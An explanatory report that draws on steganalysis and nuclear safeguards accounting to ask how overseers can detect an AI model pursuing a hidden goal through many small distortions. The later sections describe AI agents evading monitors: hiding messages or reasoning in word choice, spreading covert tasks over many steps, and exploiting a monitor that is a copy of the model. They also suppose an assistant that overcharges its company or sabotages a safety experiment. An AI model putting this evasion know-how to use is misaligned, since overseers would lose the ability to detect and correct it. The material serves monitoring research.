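Heavy tails also change how much the warden gains from a larger distortion. When errors are normal, doubling the load in an image quadruples the evidence. With the illustrative heavy-tailed errors, doubling an already large estimate makes it only about four times rarer among clean images. A sender would therefore prefer to keep adding to the same image, but each image has limited capacity. A bigger message needs more full images, and a warden can look for an unusual number of them even if each one could be due to chance. Ker noted that counting the estimates above 1 would be quite sensitive to full images but useless against other patterns.

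Heavy tails also make averages less reliable. With fewer than two degrees of freedom, the variance of the errors is infinite, and averaging N images no longer reduces the noise by the usual factor of √N. At 1.61 degrees of freedom the factor is about N^0.38, so a hundred times as many images reduce the noise by a factor of 5.7 instead of 10. Ker advised wardens to keep the tails of the detector's errors as light as possible.

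### A small bias in the detector

On the 14,000 photographs, the detector's average error was 0.00018, which is close enough to zero. On some other kinds of image, such as colour photographs that had never been compressed, it was 0.005 or more. In a large batch, even a bias of 0.001 causes a great many false alarms in every pooled test. Researchers had previously considered a bias that small insignificant because it hardly matters when judging one image. A bias of 0.005 looks exactly like a message that fills 0.5% of every image, which is larger than two of the three message sizes in the experiment.

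This is the same baseline problem in real photographs. The warden can remove the bias by training the detector on clean images of the right kind, but has to know which kind that is. If the warden instead estimates the bias along with r and p in the likelihood-ratio test, the test can still detect a message concentrated in a few full images, but not one spread over every image.

### The square root law

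The results of Ker's experiment also fit the square root law, as the sum test did when scores were normally distributed. Detection was just becoming possible, though still unreliable, when the message took up 1% of the combined capacity of 10 images, 0.3% of 100 or 0.1% of 1,000. Those messages would fill 0.1, 0.3 and 1 image. Each time the number of images rose tenfold, the total the sender could hide at similar risk rose only about threefold, roughly the square root of ten.

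*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) outlines a proof for a simplified image of n independent black or white pixels. A clean pixel is white with probability a. A message of size m affects each pixel with probability m/n, and an affected pixel is white with probability b. The warden counts the white pixels. The message changes the expected count by m × (b − a), while chance alone moves the count by at most about √n/2. If m grows faster than √n, the change eventually becomes much larger than the chance variation. If the warden sets a threshold halfway between the two expected counts, Hoeffding's inequality shows that both error rates are below exp(−m²(b − a)²/2n), which falls to zero as n grows.

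If m grows more slowly than √n, every possible test fails. The evidence in one pixel, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio), is roughly proportional to (m/n)². The pixels are independent, so the total evidence in n pixels is roughly proportional to m²/n, which falls to zero as n grows. This total limits how well any detector can perform, so the amount that a sender can safely hide grows with √n.

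The same reasoning applies to pixels in one image and to images in a collection. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested the law within single images on three real hiding methods, and Ker reports that detectors of the time performed in line with it. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) extends the proof to images in which each pixel depends on the one before.

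The law assumes that hiding a message changes the statistics of the image. If the sender knew the exact distribution of clean images and could match it, no test would work, and the safe amount would grow in proportion to n. In their review of the field, *Information Forensics and Security*, Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023) observe that nobody knows this distribution perfectly for digital media, so all practical schemes are imperfect. Text written by a language model may be different, because the model supplies the probability of each word.

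The warden can also detect messages that should be safe under the law if the secret key is too short. The sender and recipient need this key to locate the message, and Ker showed that an accurate detector exists if the key grows more slowly than the message.

A sender can hide more when whoever is looking for the message is uncertain about the background. In *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer*, Sobers, Bash and colleagues (2016) studied radio transmissions that a warden tries to notice against noise. If a jammer keeps changing the noise level unpredictably, the sender can transmit an amount proportional to n, even when the warden uses the best possible test. If the noise level is unknown but constant, the warden can measure it during quiet periods, and the square root law applies again. Sobers and colleagues also cite a proof that a sender who carefully chooses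 which parts of an image to overwrite can hide more than the square root law allows, even without this uncertainty.

### When some images hide more than others

Later experiments overturned part of Ker's ranking. *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG* (Zakaria, Chaumont and Subsol, 2019) compared six ways of spreading a message over batches of 2 to 200 compressed photographs. The message averaged 0.1 bits per number stored in the compressed files, and an image could carry at most 1 bit per number. Filling a few randomly chosen images was the easiest method to detect, and the warden caught it almost every time in batches of ten or more. Spreading the message evenly over half the images was nearly as easy to detect, and spreading it evenly over all of them ranked in the middle. The three safest methods gave each image a load that depended on its content, and the best of them stayed hard to detect until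 batches reached about 100 images.

Ker's likelihood-ratio calculation would have favoured concentrating such a large message in a few images. The results probably differ because his detector's errors had very heavy tails. A newer detector that recognises full images more reliably would remove most of that advantage, although Zakaria and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Ker's assumption that a given load has the same effect on every image also turned out to be wrong for modern detectors. *Detector-Informed Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (Yousfi, Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2021) measured how the output of several detectors changed as the load in an image increased. The output rose steeply for images with smooth content but hardly changed for some others, even when they were nearly full. When the sender used a detector to decide where to put the message, a few of these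 insensitive images received very large loads. Fewer than 14% of all images carried more than 0.05 bits per pixel, although the average was 0.3.

This pattern concentrates the hidden bits in a few images but spreads suspicion across many. Yousfi and colleagues found that a warden who judges a batch by its most suspicious image, using only the maximum score, does very poorly against it. Averaging the scores worked better, and a weighted sum that gave more weight to images likely to carry large loads usually worked better still. In large batches, the best approach was to retrain the detector on images loaded the way the sender would load them.

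#### Batch size and the choice of images

If the sender hides a fixed amount per image on average, detection becomes harder as the batch grows, then easier. *Observing Bag Gain in JPEG Batch Steganography* (Kaziakhmedov, Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2023) explains this with a model of two kinds of image: one where hiding more data makes detection much easier, and one where it makes almost no difference. A single image may well be the first kind, but a batch of several probably includes one of the second kind, which can hold most of the message. In larger batches this advantage levels off, while the detector's evidence keeps accumulating. In compressed photographs, the safest batch had between two and eight images, and spreading the message lowered detection accuracy only modestly, by at most 0.065 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection. This benefit largely disappeared at low image quality, where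 few photographs could safely hold much data.

For a message of fixed length, however, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2024) show in *How to Form Bags in Batch Steganography* that the warden's chance of detecting it falls towards the false-alarm rate as the sender adds images. In many of their tests, a sender who favoured images that are hard to analyse needed 20% to 50% fewer images for the same risk. Favouring such images too strongly was itself detectable, because the batch no longer looked like a random selection of photographs.

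#### What the warden knows about the sender

None of the wardens in Ker's study knew how the sender had spread the message. Zakaria and colleagues trained a pooled test on examples of all six patterns, without specifying which one the sender would use. Its average error was about 2 percentage points lower than that of a test using the mean or maximum score, and within 0.8 points of that of a warden who knew the pattern. These results are encouraging, but every pattern in the final test was also in the training data, and the warden knew the average size of the message.

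In the experiments by Yousfi and colleagues, the warden knew the sender's rule but had to work out the load in each image from the image itself. With batches of 64 images, having to do this lowered the warden's accuracy only slightly, from 0.750 to 0.746 against one rule and from 0.771 to 0.757 against another.

A sender who has the warden's detector is much more dangerous. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, measured how the amount a sender could hide at a fixed risk grew with the number of images, n, up to 4,096. When both sides used the same detector, the amount grew as n^0.79 to n^0.85, well above the square root of n, because the sender could find images that the detector hardly responded to. When the warden used a different detector, growth was usually slower, even if the warden's detector was the worse of the two. A sender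 who relied on a poor detector and filled images aggressively did worst of all. The table uses these and the earlier results to show how much more a sender could hide with a hundred times as many images or pixels.

| Situation | Growth in the amount safely hidden |
|---|---|
| Sender matches the clean distribution exactly | 100 times |
| Warden can never learn the noise level | 100 times |
| Sender has the warden's own detector | 38 to 50 times |
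| Warden averages scores with tails as heavy as Ker's | 17 times |
| Square root law | 10 times |
| Aggressive sender relies on a poor detector that differs from the warden's | 2 to 6 times |

Dworetzky and Fridrich advise wardens to keep their detector secret and make it different from any that the sender is likely to have. But a different design is only a partial defence, because a cautious sender with one kind of neural network still beat the square root law against wardens with other kinds.

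### From photographs to AI outputs

A monitor that scores a purchasing assistant's recommendations resembles a warden's detector, and the overseer can check it for the same weaknesses. The overseer can measure how often honest work gets extreme scores. If one honest order in 5,000 looks as suspicious as a file with a missing bid, an alarm on the highest score will be of little use over 10,000 orders. The overseer can also add known distortions to a sample of honest outputs and see how much the scores change. The monitor may respond strongly to a padded price for office chairs but hardly at all to one for specialised software, which few people know how to value. A large overpayment for software would then be as hard to detect as a large message hidden in an image where the detector is insensitive to changes, so human reviewers should spend more of their time on software orders.

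The results on shared detectors suggest a risk in monitoring a model with a copy of itself. The model might predict which distortions its copy would miss, much as a sender who has the warden's detector can. The image experiments do not show that language models can do this, but they are a reason to use several different monitors and to keep at least one out of the model's training.

Other parts of the analogy are weaker. Image researchers can train a detector on thousands of photographs they know to be clean. Overseers have no AI model they know to be honest, so they should expect worse baseline errors than a warden faces.

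Unlike a message, a hidden goal may also need no fixed length and no recipient who can read it. A model might have to act only once to reverse the result of one crucial safety experiment, however many other tasks it performs. This resembles hiding a fixed message in an ever larger batch of images, where the warden's power to detect it falls towards the false-alarm rate. The comparison does not hold if the overseer already knows which experiment is crucial and examines it separately.

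The warden has only the photographs that the sender chose to send, but an overseer can often give the model the same task again, change one detail, or ask a different model to do it. If the assistant recommends the favoured supplier for a large contract, the overseer can swap the suppliers' names and see whether the recommendation follows the name or the offer. Ker's warden could not make a similar comparison, because the sender keeps the clean version of a loaded photograph.

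## Do checks that catch a sudden loss also catch a slow one?

An overseer who watches an AI model at work has to decide whether something has gone wrong while outputs are still arriving, whereas Ker's warden judged a finished collection of photographs. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. Someone could take plutonium from a plant all at once (*abrupt diversion*) or a little at a time over months (*protracted diversion*). A check designed for abrupt diversion usually misses protracted diversion, so inspectors also use tests that combine measurements over a longer period. How well those tests work depends mostly on whether the measurement errors repeat.

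### The material balance

Inspectors start from the *material balance*, which is opening stock plus receipts minus shipments minus closing stock. A plant that begins the month with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships 19 kg and ends with 40.6 kg has a balance of 0.4 kg. If nobody took anything and every measurement were perfect, the balance would be zero. But some of the plutonium is in solution, some is stuck in the equipment, and every term has a measurement error. Because many separate errors add up, the balance is roughly normally distributed around the true loss.

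As Burr, Bonner and colleagues explain in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, an inspector who looks only for losses and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm when the balance exceeds 1.65 standard deviations. A loss must reach 3.3 standard deviations to have a 95% chance of being detected. Detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium with that probability, a common goal, requires a standard deviation of 2.4 kg or less.

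Large plants cannot achieve this. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) considers a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year with an error of 0.3%, or 24 kg. A loss would have to reach about 79 kg to have a 95% chance of being detected. A loss of 8 kg would raise an alarm about one time in ten, compared with one in twenty when nothing is missing.

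The operator might also falsify the records, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency remeasure a random sample of items. They run a single-item test on each difference between their figure and the operator's, and a pooled test on the average of those differences.

### One large loss or twelve small ones

Suppose a plant closes its balance every month, the monthly errors are independent, and a thief takes a total of three times the standard deviation of one month's error. Each of the twelve tests could raise a false alarm, so the inspector must raise the threshold from 1.65 to 2.63 standard deviations to keep the yearly false-alarm rate at 5%. The table gives the chance of an alarm during the year.

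| Test | All taken in one month | One twelfth taken each month |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve monthly tests | 66% | 10% |
| One test of the yearly total | 22% | 22% |

In the month of a sudden theft, the balance averages 3, which is above the threshold. A slow theft raises each month's balance by only 0.25, so any month that crosses the threshold probably does so by chance. Like the sum test for suspicion scores, the yearly total does not depend on how the theft is spread over the year, but it includes the noise from all twelve months.

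Closing the books more often therefore makes a sudden loss easier to detect and a slow one harder. Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech showed in 1981 that a yearly balance is better than monthly ones at detecting the protracted diversion that is hardest to detect. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, recall that some people in the 1980s nevertheless expected monthly balances to detect losses better at the same plant.

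### The cumulative sum test

A yearly test may come months after a theft began. With the *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, the inspector instead updates a running total every period. The total starts at zero. Each period, the inspector divides the balance by its standard deviation, subtracts a fixed allowance k and adds the result to the total. The inspector resets the total to zero if it falls below zero, and raises an alarm if it rises above a limit h. In symbols, the total after period t is S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), where x(t) is the standardised balance.

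The best allowance, k, is half the shift that the inspector wants to detect. The total then falls by k per period on average when there is no loss, and rises by k when there is a loss of that size. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, justifies the reset on the grounds that a negative total only means that recent data look normal. Without the reset, a long honest period could push the total far below zero, and a later theft would then take longer to detect.

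Here is an example with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 0.3 | −0.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 5.1 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in period 8, although no balance comes close to three standard deviations.

Statisticians compare such tests by the average number of readings before an alarm. The first four rows below come from *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, an article by the statistical software maker JMP, and the last is a calculation with the same settings. Both tests can detect shifts in either direction.

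| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Fixed limit of 3 | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of half a standard deviation about four times as fast as the fixed limit, even though it raises fewer false alarms. For a shift of three standard deviations, the fixed limit is slightly faster. Detection can still be slow, since 139 monthly balances take nearly twelve years to collect.

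The table also assumes that the shift lasts. If a thief takes three standard deviations in one month and then stops, the fixed limit has a single 50% chance of raising an alarm. The same theft adds only 2.5 to the CUSUM on average, half of what an alarm requires. Inspectors can therefore run two CUSUMs at once, one with a large allowance and a low limit for abrupt losses, and the other with a small allowance and a high limit for protracted ones.

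### Errors that repeat every month

Random errors partly cancel when inspectors add balances together, but systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated instrument, accumulate. Suppose the plant that handles 8,000 kg a year has an error of 2 kg in each monthly balance. If the errors are random, the yearly total has an error of 2 × √12, or 6.9 kg. If the same error recurs every month, the yearly error is 2 × 12, or 24 kg, and the smallest loss that inspectors can detect with 95% probability rises from 23 kg to 79 kg.

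As with a wrong baseline, waiting longer doesn't help in the second case, because the error grows as fast as the theft. Recalibrating helps because it replaces the old systematic error with a new one, and over many calibrations these errors can partly cancel.

Bonner and colleagues measured how much this matters by simulating a year of monthly balances 100,000 times for each of three plants. The slow thief takes 0.3 standard deviations every month. The sudden thief takes 3 standard deviations once, in the first, sixth or last month. The slow thief takes a fifth more in total, so should, if anything, be easier to detect. The simulated inspectors aimed for a 5% false-alarm rate per year. The "ideal test" in the table uses the exact amount and timing of the thefts.

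| Share of monthly error variance that repeats | Theft | Monthly threshold | Two CUSUMs | Ideal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Slow | 7% | 74% | 82% |
| 1% | Sudden | 58% | 80–98% | 99–100% |
| 33% | Slow | 7% | 10% | 15% |
| 33% | Sudden | 60% | 52–79% | 98% |
| 67% | Slow | 7% | 7% | 11% |
| 67% | Sudden | 66% | 52–98% | 100% |

The threshold is nearly useless against slow theft in every plant. The pair of CUSUMs detects both patterns well when hardly any error repeats, but when a third of the error variance repeats, even the ideal test rarely detects the slow theft. Each plant's losses are in units of its own standard deviation, so readers can use the table to compare patterns within a plant, but not to tell which plant would lose more plutonium.

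The good result in the 1% case depends on how errors carry over between monthly balances, which is specific to accounting. That plant holds ten times as much plutonium as it receives in a month, so most of its error comes from measuring the stock. One month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so an error that makes one balance too low makes the next too high. The tests therefore first subtract from each balance the amount predicted from earlier balances. A single CUSUM detected 71% of the slow thefts with this correction and 18% without it.

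Inspectors have to estimate the size of their errors, and poor estimates weaken some tests more than others. Bonner and colleagues assumed an uncertainty of 30% in the random errors and 50% in the systematic ones, and simulated a thief who takes one standard deviation a month for four months. In the 1% plant, the power of the CUSUM stayed between 96% and 100%, while the power of a simple running total without resets ranged from 11% to 92%.

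Another approach is to learn the systematic error and subtract it. Cipiti, Durán and colleagues (2011), in *Fully Integrated Safeguards and Security for Reprocessing Plant Monitoring*, did this in a plant simulated at Sandia National Laboratories. In one test, 8 kg was removed over 300 hours, and a CUSUM raised an alarm after about 25 hours, when about 0.7 kg was gone. With different settings, it also detected a loss spread over 1,600 hours in another part of the plant. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation kept each systematic error constant, while real instruments drift. If a theft is already under way while the error is being learned, the correction subtracts the theft along with the error.

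### The pattern that is hardest to detect

Avenhaus and Jaech's result follows from the form of the best test. Let Σ be the table of variances and covariances of the monthly errors, and λ the list of monthly losses. If the inspector knows λ, the best test weights the monthly balances by Σ⁻¹λ. The pattern that is hardest to detect makes each month's loss proportional to the sum of that month's row in Σ, which measures how strongly its error moves with the errors of the whole year. The weights then become equal, so the best test is the yearly total. In Bonner and colleagues' 1% plant, this pattern would reduce the power of the ideal test from 82% to about 73% for the same total loss. The thief would have to know the plant's entire error structure to achieve this modest reduction.

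Servais and Goldschmidt (1971), in *Safeguards Inspection*, modelled inspectors who follow fixed rules about how much uncertainty to tolerate and for how long. The hardest pattern for these inspectors to detect was erratic withdrawals with occasional returns. Servais and Goldschmidt concluded that inspectors must also set a limit on unexplained *gains*, which they called "a quite unexpected result". An overseer of the purchasing assistant could apply the same rule by investigating weeks in which the assistant is unusually generous to the favoured supplier's rivals.

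### What other checks add

Frequent accounting is still useful against abrupt diversion, because it detects the loss sooner and narrows down when it occurred. Plants can add *process monitoring*, which tracks tank levels, flows, temperatures and similar readings, often every few minutes. Comparing two readings taken from the same tank while nothing flows in or out cancels much of the systematic error. But most of these readings measure the plutonium only indirectly, through the solution that contains it.

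Burr, Hamada and colleagues simulated a plant with 13 monitored vessels and an overall balance, and ran a CUSUM on each of the 14 series. The largest of the 14 CUSUMs was better than their average at detecting a loss from the input vessel alone. The input readings had a standard deviation of 0.04 units, against 0.70 for the overall balance, so the same loss was about 17 times as large relative to the noise. The average was better when the loss was spread over all the vessels. If the loss is also spread over many periods, the overall balance alone can be the strongest test, because examining every vessel separately adds noise.

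Even a good test can miss a theft that spans two accounting periods. If inspectors judge each year separately, a thief can take half the material late in one year and half early in the next. Each year's test then covers only half the loss and is less likely to detect it. Burr and colleagues therefore carry part of the running total over from one period to the next.

Slow theft is more dangerous for the thief when physical security responds to each removal, regardless of the amount taken. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Protracted Theft Analysis*, a training module, counts every removal as another chance for guards, cameras or radiation detectors to catch the thief. If each removal carries a 5% risk of detection, five removals of 1,000 g carry a total risk of 23%, while twenty of 250 g carry 64%. The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, but a guard who has overlooked a method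 once may overlook it every time.

Reading an AI model's reasoning could be such a check if the model has to think about its hidden goal before each small distortion.

### AI monitors with and without a memory

Some AI monitors score each message separately, as the monthly threshold checks each balance. Others score everything the agent and its user have done so far. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared the two in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, using conversations in which a user splits a harmful task into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. With false alarms held to 10%, a monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, and one given the whole conversation caught 96%.

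The first figure is surprisingly high for a monitor without a memory. In many of these conversations, the agent does something recognisably harmful, such as writing a phishing email, well before it completes the task. A $50 distortion in a purchase order is not recognisably harmful on its own, so the experiment probably understates how much memory helps a monitor detect a goal hidden in many small distortions.

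More context also made one kind of monitor worse. In another set of conversations, a tool result such as an email contained a malicious instruction, which the agent either obeyed or ignored. A monitor that read the whole record and judged whether its contents added up to something harmful could barely tell whether the agent had obeyed, and no threshold brought its false-alarm rate below 63%. A monitor that read the same record but judged only the agent's current action caught 99.7% of the harmful cases at the 10% false-alarm rate, and 94% of the split tasks. An overseer that can run only one of these monitors should probably choose the one that judges actions.

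Pramod and colleagues also counted how often a monitor's first alarm came after the agent's first harmful commitment but before the task was complete. On split tasks, the best monitor's first alarm came in this window only about half the time, mainly because monitors raised alarms too early. An early alarm may be acceptable to an overseer who only wants to know whether to investigate, but it is a problem if every alarm stops the agent's work.

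In these experiments the user or an outsider causes the harm, and the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. Pramod and colleagues cite a closer parallel, a 2026 study by Josh Hills, Ida Caspary and Asa Cooper Stickland in which an agent spread a covert task over several proposed code changes. The only monitor that caught it tracked suspicion as it built up over time, and monitors that were just shown more of the history failed. A monitor that rereads a long record may judge each step harmless again, whereas a CUSUM keeps the small suspicion that each step added.

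An overseer could also run a CUSUM on a monitor's scores. The $50 tilt raises the purchasing assistant's suspicion score by 0.07 standard deviations. With an allowance of 0.035 and a limit of about 87, a CUSUM would raise a false alarm roughly once in 200,000 orders, or twenty years of work. It would detect the tilt after about 2,100 orders on average, which is eleven weeks. By then the overpayment would be $105,000, compared with $500,000 over a full year. The steered contract, with a score of about 3.6, would barely move the CUSUM, so the overseer would still need a single-item test. These figures assume that the scores are independent and the baseline is exact.

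### Plutonium is conserved, but influence is not

An honest plant's plutonium balance averages zero whatever the plant did that month, because plutonium doesn't appear or vanish except through radioactive decay, which physicists can calculate. Physics therefore gives inspectors their baseline, and they only need to estimate the errors around it. No such law fixes how often an honest assistant would recommend a particular supplier, and the overseer can't take stock at the end of the year to find out how much influence the assistant has diverted.

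The detection rates should not carry over to AI, but the relative strengths of the tests should, because they depend only on noisy scores and the size and timing of a shift. An AI monitor's errors are also likely to repeat. A monitor that rates an inflated software price as normal will probably do so again next month, and overseers have no equivalent of the reference material of known mass that inspectors use to recalibrate their instruments. The plants where a third or more of the error variance repeats are therefore a more realistic guide for slow distortions than the one where almost none does.

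Some of what an AI agent handles *is* conserved, and an overseer could check it with a real balance. A company can subtract the computing time used by its logged jobs from the total time its machines were running, and a secret training run would appear as unexplained time. Money is conserved too, but a financial balance detects theft, not overpayment. If the assistant steers a contract so that the company pays $500,000 too much, the accounts still balance because the supplier received everything the company paid.

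## Can language models hide information or reasoning in many small choices of wording?

A company can check its spending and computing time against records, but it has no such records for wording. An AI purchasing assistant picks between synonyms, orders its points and decides where to end a sentence thousands of times a day. It could use those choices to pass a message to another AI agent, or to leave itself notes that look like ordinary work. In principle, such a message can be impossible to detect by examining the text. In experiments, models learn to hide messages fairly easily but mostly fail to hide reasoning, because that requires working something out in the hidden text instead of just copying it there.

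### Text that no test can tell apart

Ker measured how well particular detectors worked. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, asked how well the best possible detector could work. Let P(x) be the probability that an innocent sender produces the text x, and Q(x) the probability that a sender with a hidden message produces it. Cachin measures the distance between the two distributions by their relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

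D = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum is over all possible texts, and D is measured in bits. A method of hiding messages is ε-secure if D is at most ε. It is *perfectly secure* if D is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical.

This distance limits every test an overseer could run. Suppose it is 0.01 bits per email and the overseer must never accuse an honest sender. Cachin's bound implies that the overseer will miss at least 2^−0.01, or 99.3%, of the emails that carry a message. The distances of independent emails add up, so if a sender hides something in every email, the chance of missing it is at least 50% after 100 emails and at least 0.1% after 1,000. Small traces eventually expose the sender, as they did in the sum test. But if the distance is zero, any test will flag a guilty sender exactly as often as an innocent one, no matter how many emails it pools.

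A sender who hides a message in new text from a language model can avoid the limit that the square root law sets on hiding one in an existing photograph. A program draws each word at random from the model's probabilities. An encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key, so the sender can use it in place of some of that randomness without changing how often any given text appears.

Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2022) that a method of hiding messages in text is perfectly secure if and only if it pairs encrypted messages with texts so that, averaged over all messages, every text is as likely as it would be with no hidden message. They tried one such method with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and with models that generate speech and images. The measured distance between the probabilities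 of outputs with and without hidden messages was about the size of the computer's rounding errors. For three earlier methods it was many orders of magnitude larger.

The proof assumes that the sender and receiver already share a secret key and that everybody knows the exact distribution of innocent text. Cachin warned that the second assumption can make the theory misleading. A string of encrypted bits is perfectly secure wherever random bits are normal, but no prison warden would let inmates exchange random bits. Similarly, text that perfectly imitates GPT-2 looks innocent only where people expect GPT-2's writing. AI agents make the second assumption more realistic, since a company that lets its agents email each other expects those emails to read like a model's output.

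Perfect security also limits what a hidden message can do. The purchasing assistant could not use one to overcharge the company by $50 an order, because the buyers have no key and respond only to what the text ordinarily conveys. If its recommendations have the same distribution as an honest assistant's, the buyers will make the same decisions on average. Any bias that changes those decisions must change the distribution of the text, and a pooled test could then detect it if the overseer knew the baseline. Perfect security can hide a message between two parties who share a key, or a model's notes to itself, but not a bias that influences readers who lack the key.

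A language model can't easily hide information undetectably in its wording unaided, because in normal use it supplies only the probabilities, while the company's software draws the words. An agent that can write and run its own programs has more options. Rippin (2026), in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, concludes that the main obstacle for such agents is now coordination rather than ability, because two agents acting independently must settle on compatible methods and keys. Repeated contact may partly solve that problem. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), agents that started with no shared code learned over many exchanges to pass on a confidential finding while a monitor read every message.

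### Messages, illegible reasoning and hidden reasoning

Researchers have used the word "steganography" for abilities that differ greatly in difficulty. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes three of them. A model hides a *message* when it puts information it already has into innocent-looking text, such as a rival's bid in a delivery update. Its reasoning is *illegible* when it works through a problem in a form that people can't follow, though they can see that something is odd. It hides its *reasoning* when it works through one problem in text that seems to be about another, such as comparing ways to favour a supplier in what looks like a note on delivery dates.

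Schulz and colleagues asked models to answer an ordinary question while secretly keeping track of something else, such as which of five cups hid a ball after a series of moves. To test whether models could hide messages, they put the values to hide in the prompt. To test for hidden reasoning, they made the model work out each value as it wrote. Another model, GPT-5-mini, rated how suspicious each answer looked from 1 to 10, and they counted answers rated 3 or lower as covert.

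They taught the models in three ways: with instructions and examples in the prompt, with reinforcement learning (which rewards a model's own successful attempts), and with supervised fine-tuning on correctly worked examples. They also used a packing puzzle as the ordinary question, in which the model tries several ways of packing a set of items and reports the best. This gives the model many choices that hardly matter.

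| Teaching method | Hidden messages | Illegible reasoning | Hidden reasoning | Hidden reasoning in the packing puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | Several models both accurate and covert | Only GPT-5.5 improved on the cups task | No model improved on the cups task | Only GPT-5.5 succeeded, out of nine models |
| Reinforcement learning | Learned in about 100 steps | Learned almost immediately | 69% accuracy after 760 steps, where guessing gives 50% | Learned in about 20 steps |
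| Supervised fine-tuning | Learned in 300 to 2,100 steps | Learned within 200 steps | Learned in 900 to 10,200 steps in six cases, not learned in five | Learned much faster than with other questions |

When hidden reasoning failed, the models usually got the first few hidden values right and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those first values internally and then wrote them down, which is only hiding a message. For hidden reasoning, the model would have to read each value back and use it to calculate the next.

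In the packing puzzle, GPT-5.5 kept all 24 hidden values correct and answered the secret question correctly 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. To test whether the successful models used their hidden notes, the researchers changed one value. Beyond the first three or four values, no model returned to the correct sequence. Some carried the error forward and others lost track completely. This is fairly good evidence that the models relied on the notes, although an altered note could also confuse a model because it is unfamiliar.

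Schulz and colleagues suggest that hidden reasoning is hard because the model must do too much at once for each piece of text: read its last hidden value, calculate the next one, hide that, and still answer the ordinary question sensibly. The packing puzzle makes the last task much easier because any packing is acceptable. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

If this is right, overseers should look most closely at places where an agent has many arbitrary choices. Schulz and colleagues give variable names in computer code as an example. For the purchasing assistant, it might be the order in which it lists equally good offers. A company can easily remove some of this freedom by having a separate program sort the offers alphabetically.

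The results are good news for anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning, particularly because the researchers explicitly taught the behaviour and gave frequent feedback. But they used reinforcement learning only on small and mid-sized models, and tested frontier models only with prompts. Larger models also did better in one important comparison, where the reward in the packing puzzle depended only on the final answer and not on using the hidden notes. A model with 35 billion parameters stayed at chance, while one with 397 billion used the notes anyway and reached 100% accuracy within 30 steps.

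GPT-5-mini also judged each answer separately, so "covert" here means that an answer passes when judged on its own. Unlike a perfectly secure method, the methods these models used change the statistics of the text, so a test that pooled thousands of answers would probably detect some of what GPT-5-mini missed.

Counting how often the receiving model recovers a message is also an unreliable measure of how much is hidden. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote 7,200 texts that were each supposed to carry a short private message. In 168 texts, a program could reconstruct the message when the receiving model had failed to. In 706, the program found the message in patterns that the instructions had not specified. An overseer who checked only for the expected pattern, or only for successful communication, would have missed those texts. Recovery counts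 can also overstate how much the receiving model reads from the text. When the researchers changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, the model still gave the original message in 44.

### Computation that leaves no trace in the words

A language model runs its whole network again for every token, so writing more text gives it more computation. If it answers better after writing a long, innocent-looking passage, the passage need not contain hidden reasoning. A fair test compares the model's answers after the passage with its answers after meaningless filler of similar length.

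Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested the effect of filler alone on 13 models by putting the same fixed sequence before every answer. With the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on longer arithmetic problems. Several other models gained nothing. Extra computation may not explain all of the gain, because in an experiment on another model, some of it remained even when the filler had no access to the question.

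They also gave Opus 4.5 a secret rule to withhold its answer whenever the correct answer was odd. When the rule applied, the model obeyed it 33.5% of the time without filler and 44.5% with filler, and its multiplication stayed just as accurate. Inspecting the filler could not have revealed this, because the filler was identical every time. The effect is small, however, and filler made no significant difference with two more complicated rules.

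Baherwani and colleagues then looked for information hidden in meaningful reasoning. They gave the model Qwen3-235B two questions at a time, rewarded it for answering the second correctly, and penalized it if its reasoning about the first seemed to contain work on the second. The model reached 96.5% accuracy, but replacing its reasoning about the first question with a single random token did not lower its accuracy. The model had learned to write text with no useful content there. None of the rewards they tried led it to carry useful information from one question to the other. In a separate experiment, they rewarded Qwen3-235B for reasoning that misled a second model, and it did learn to use some of its visible words as private signals.

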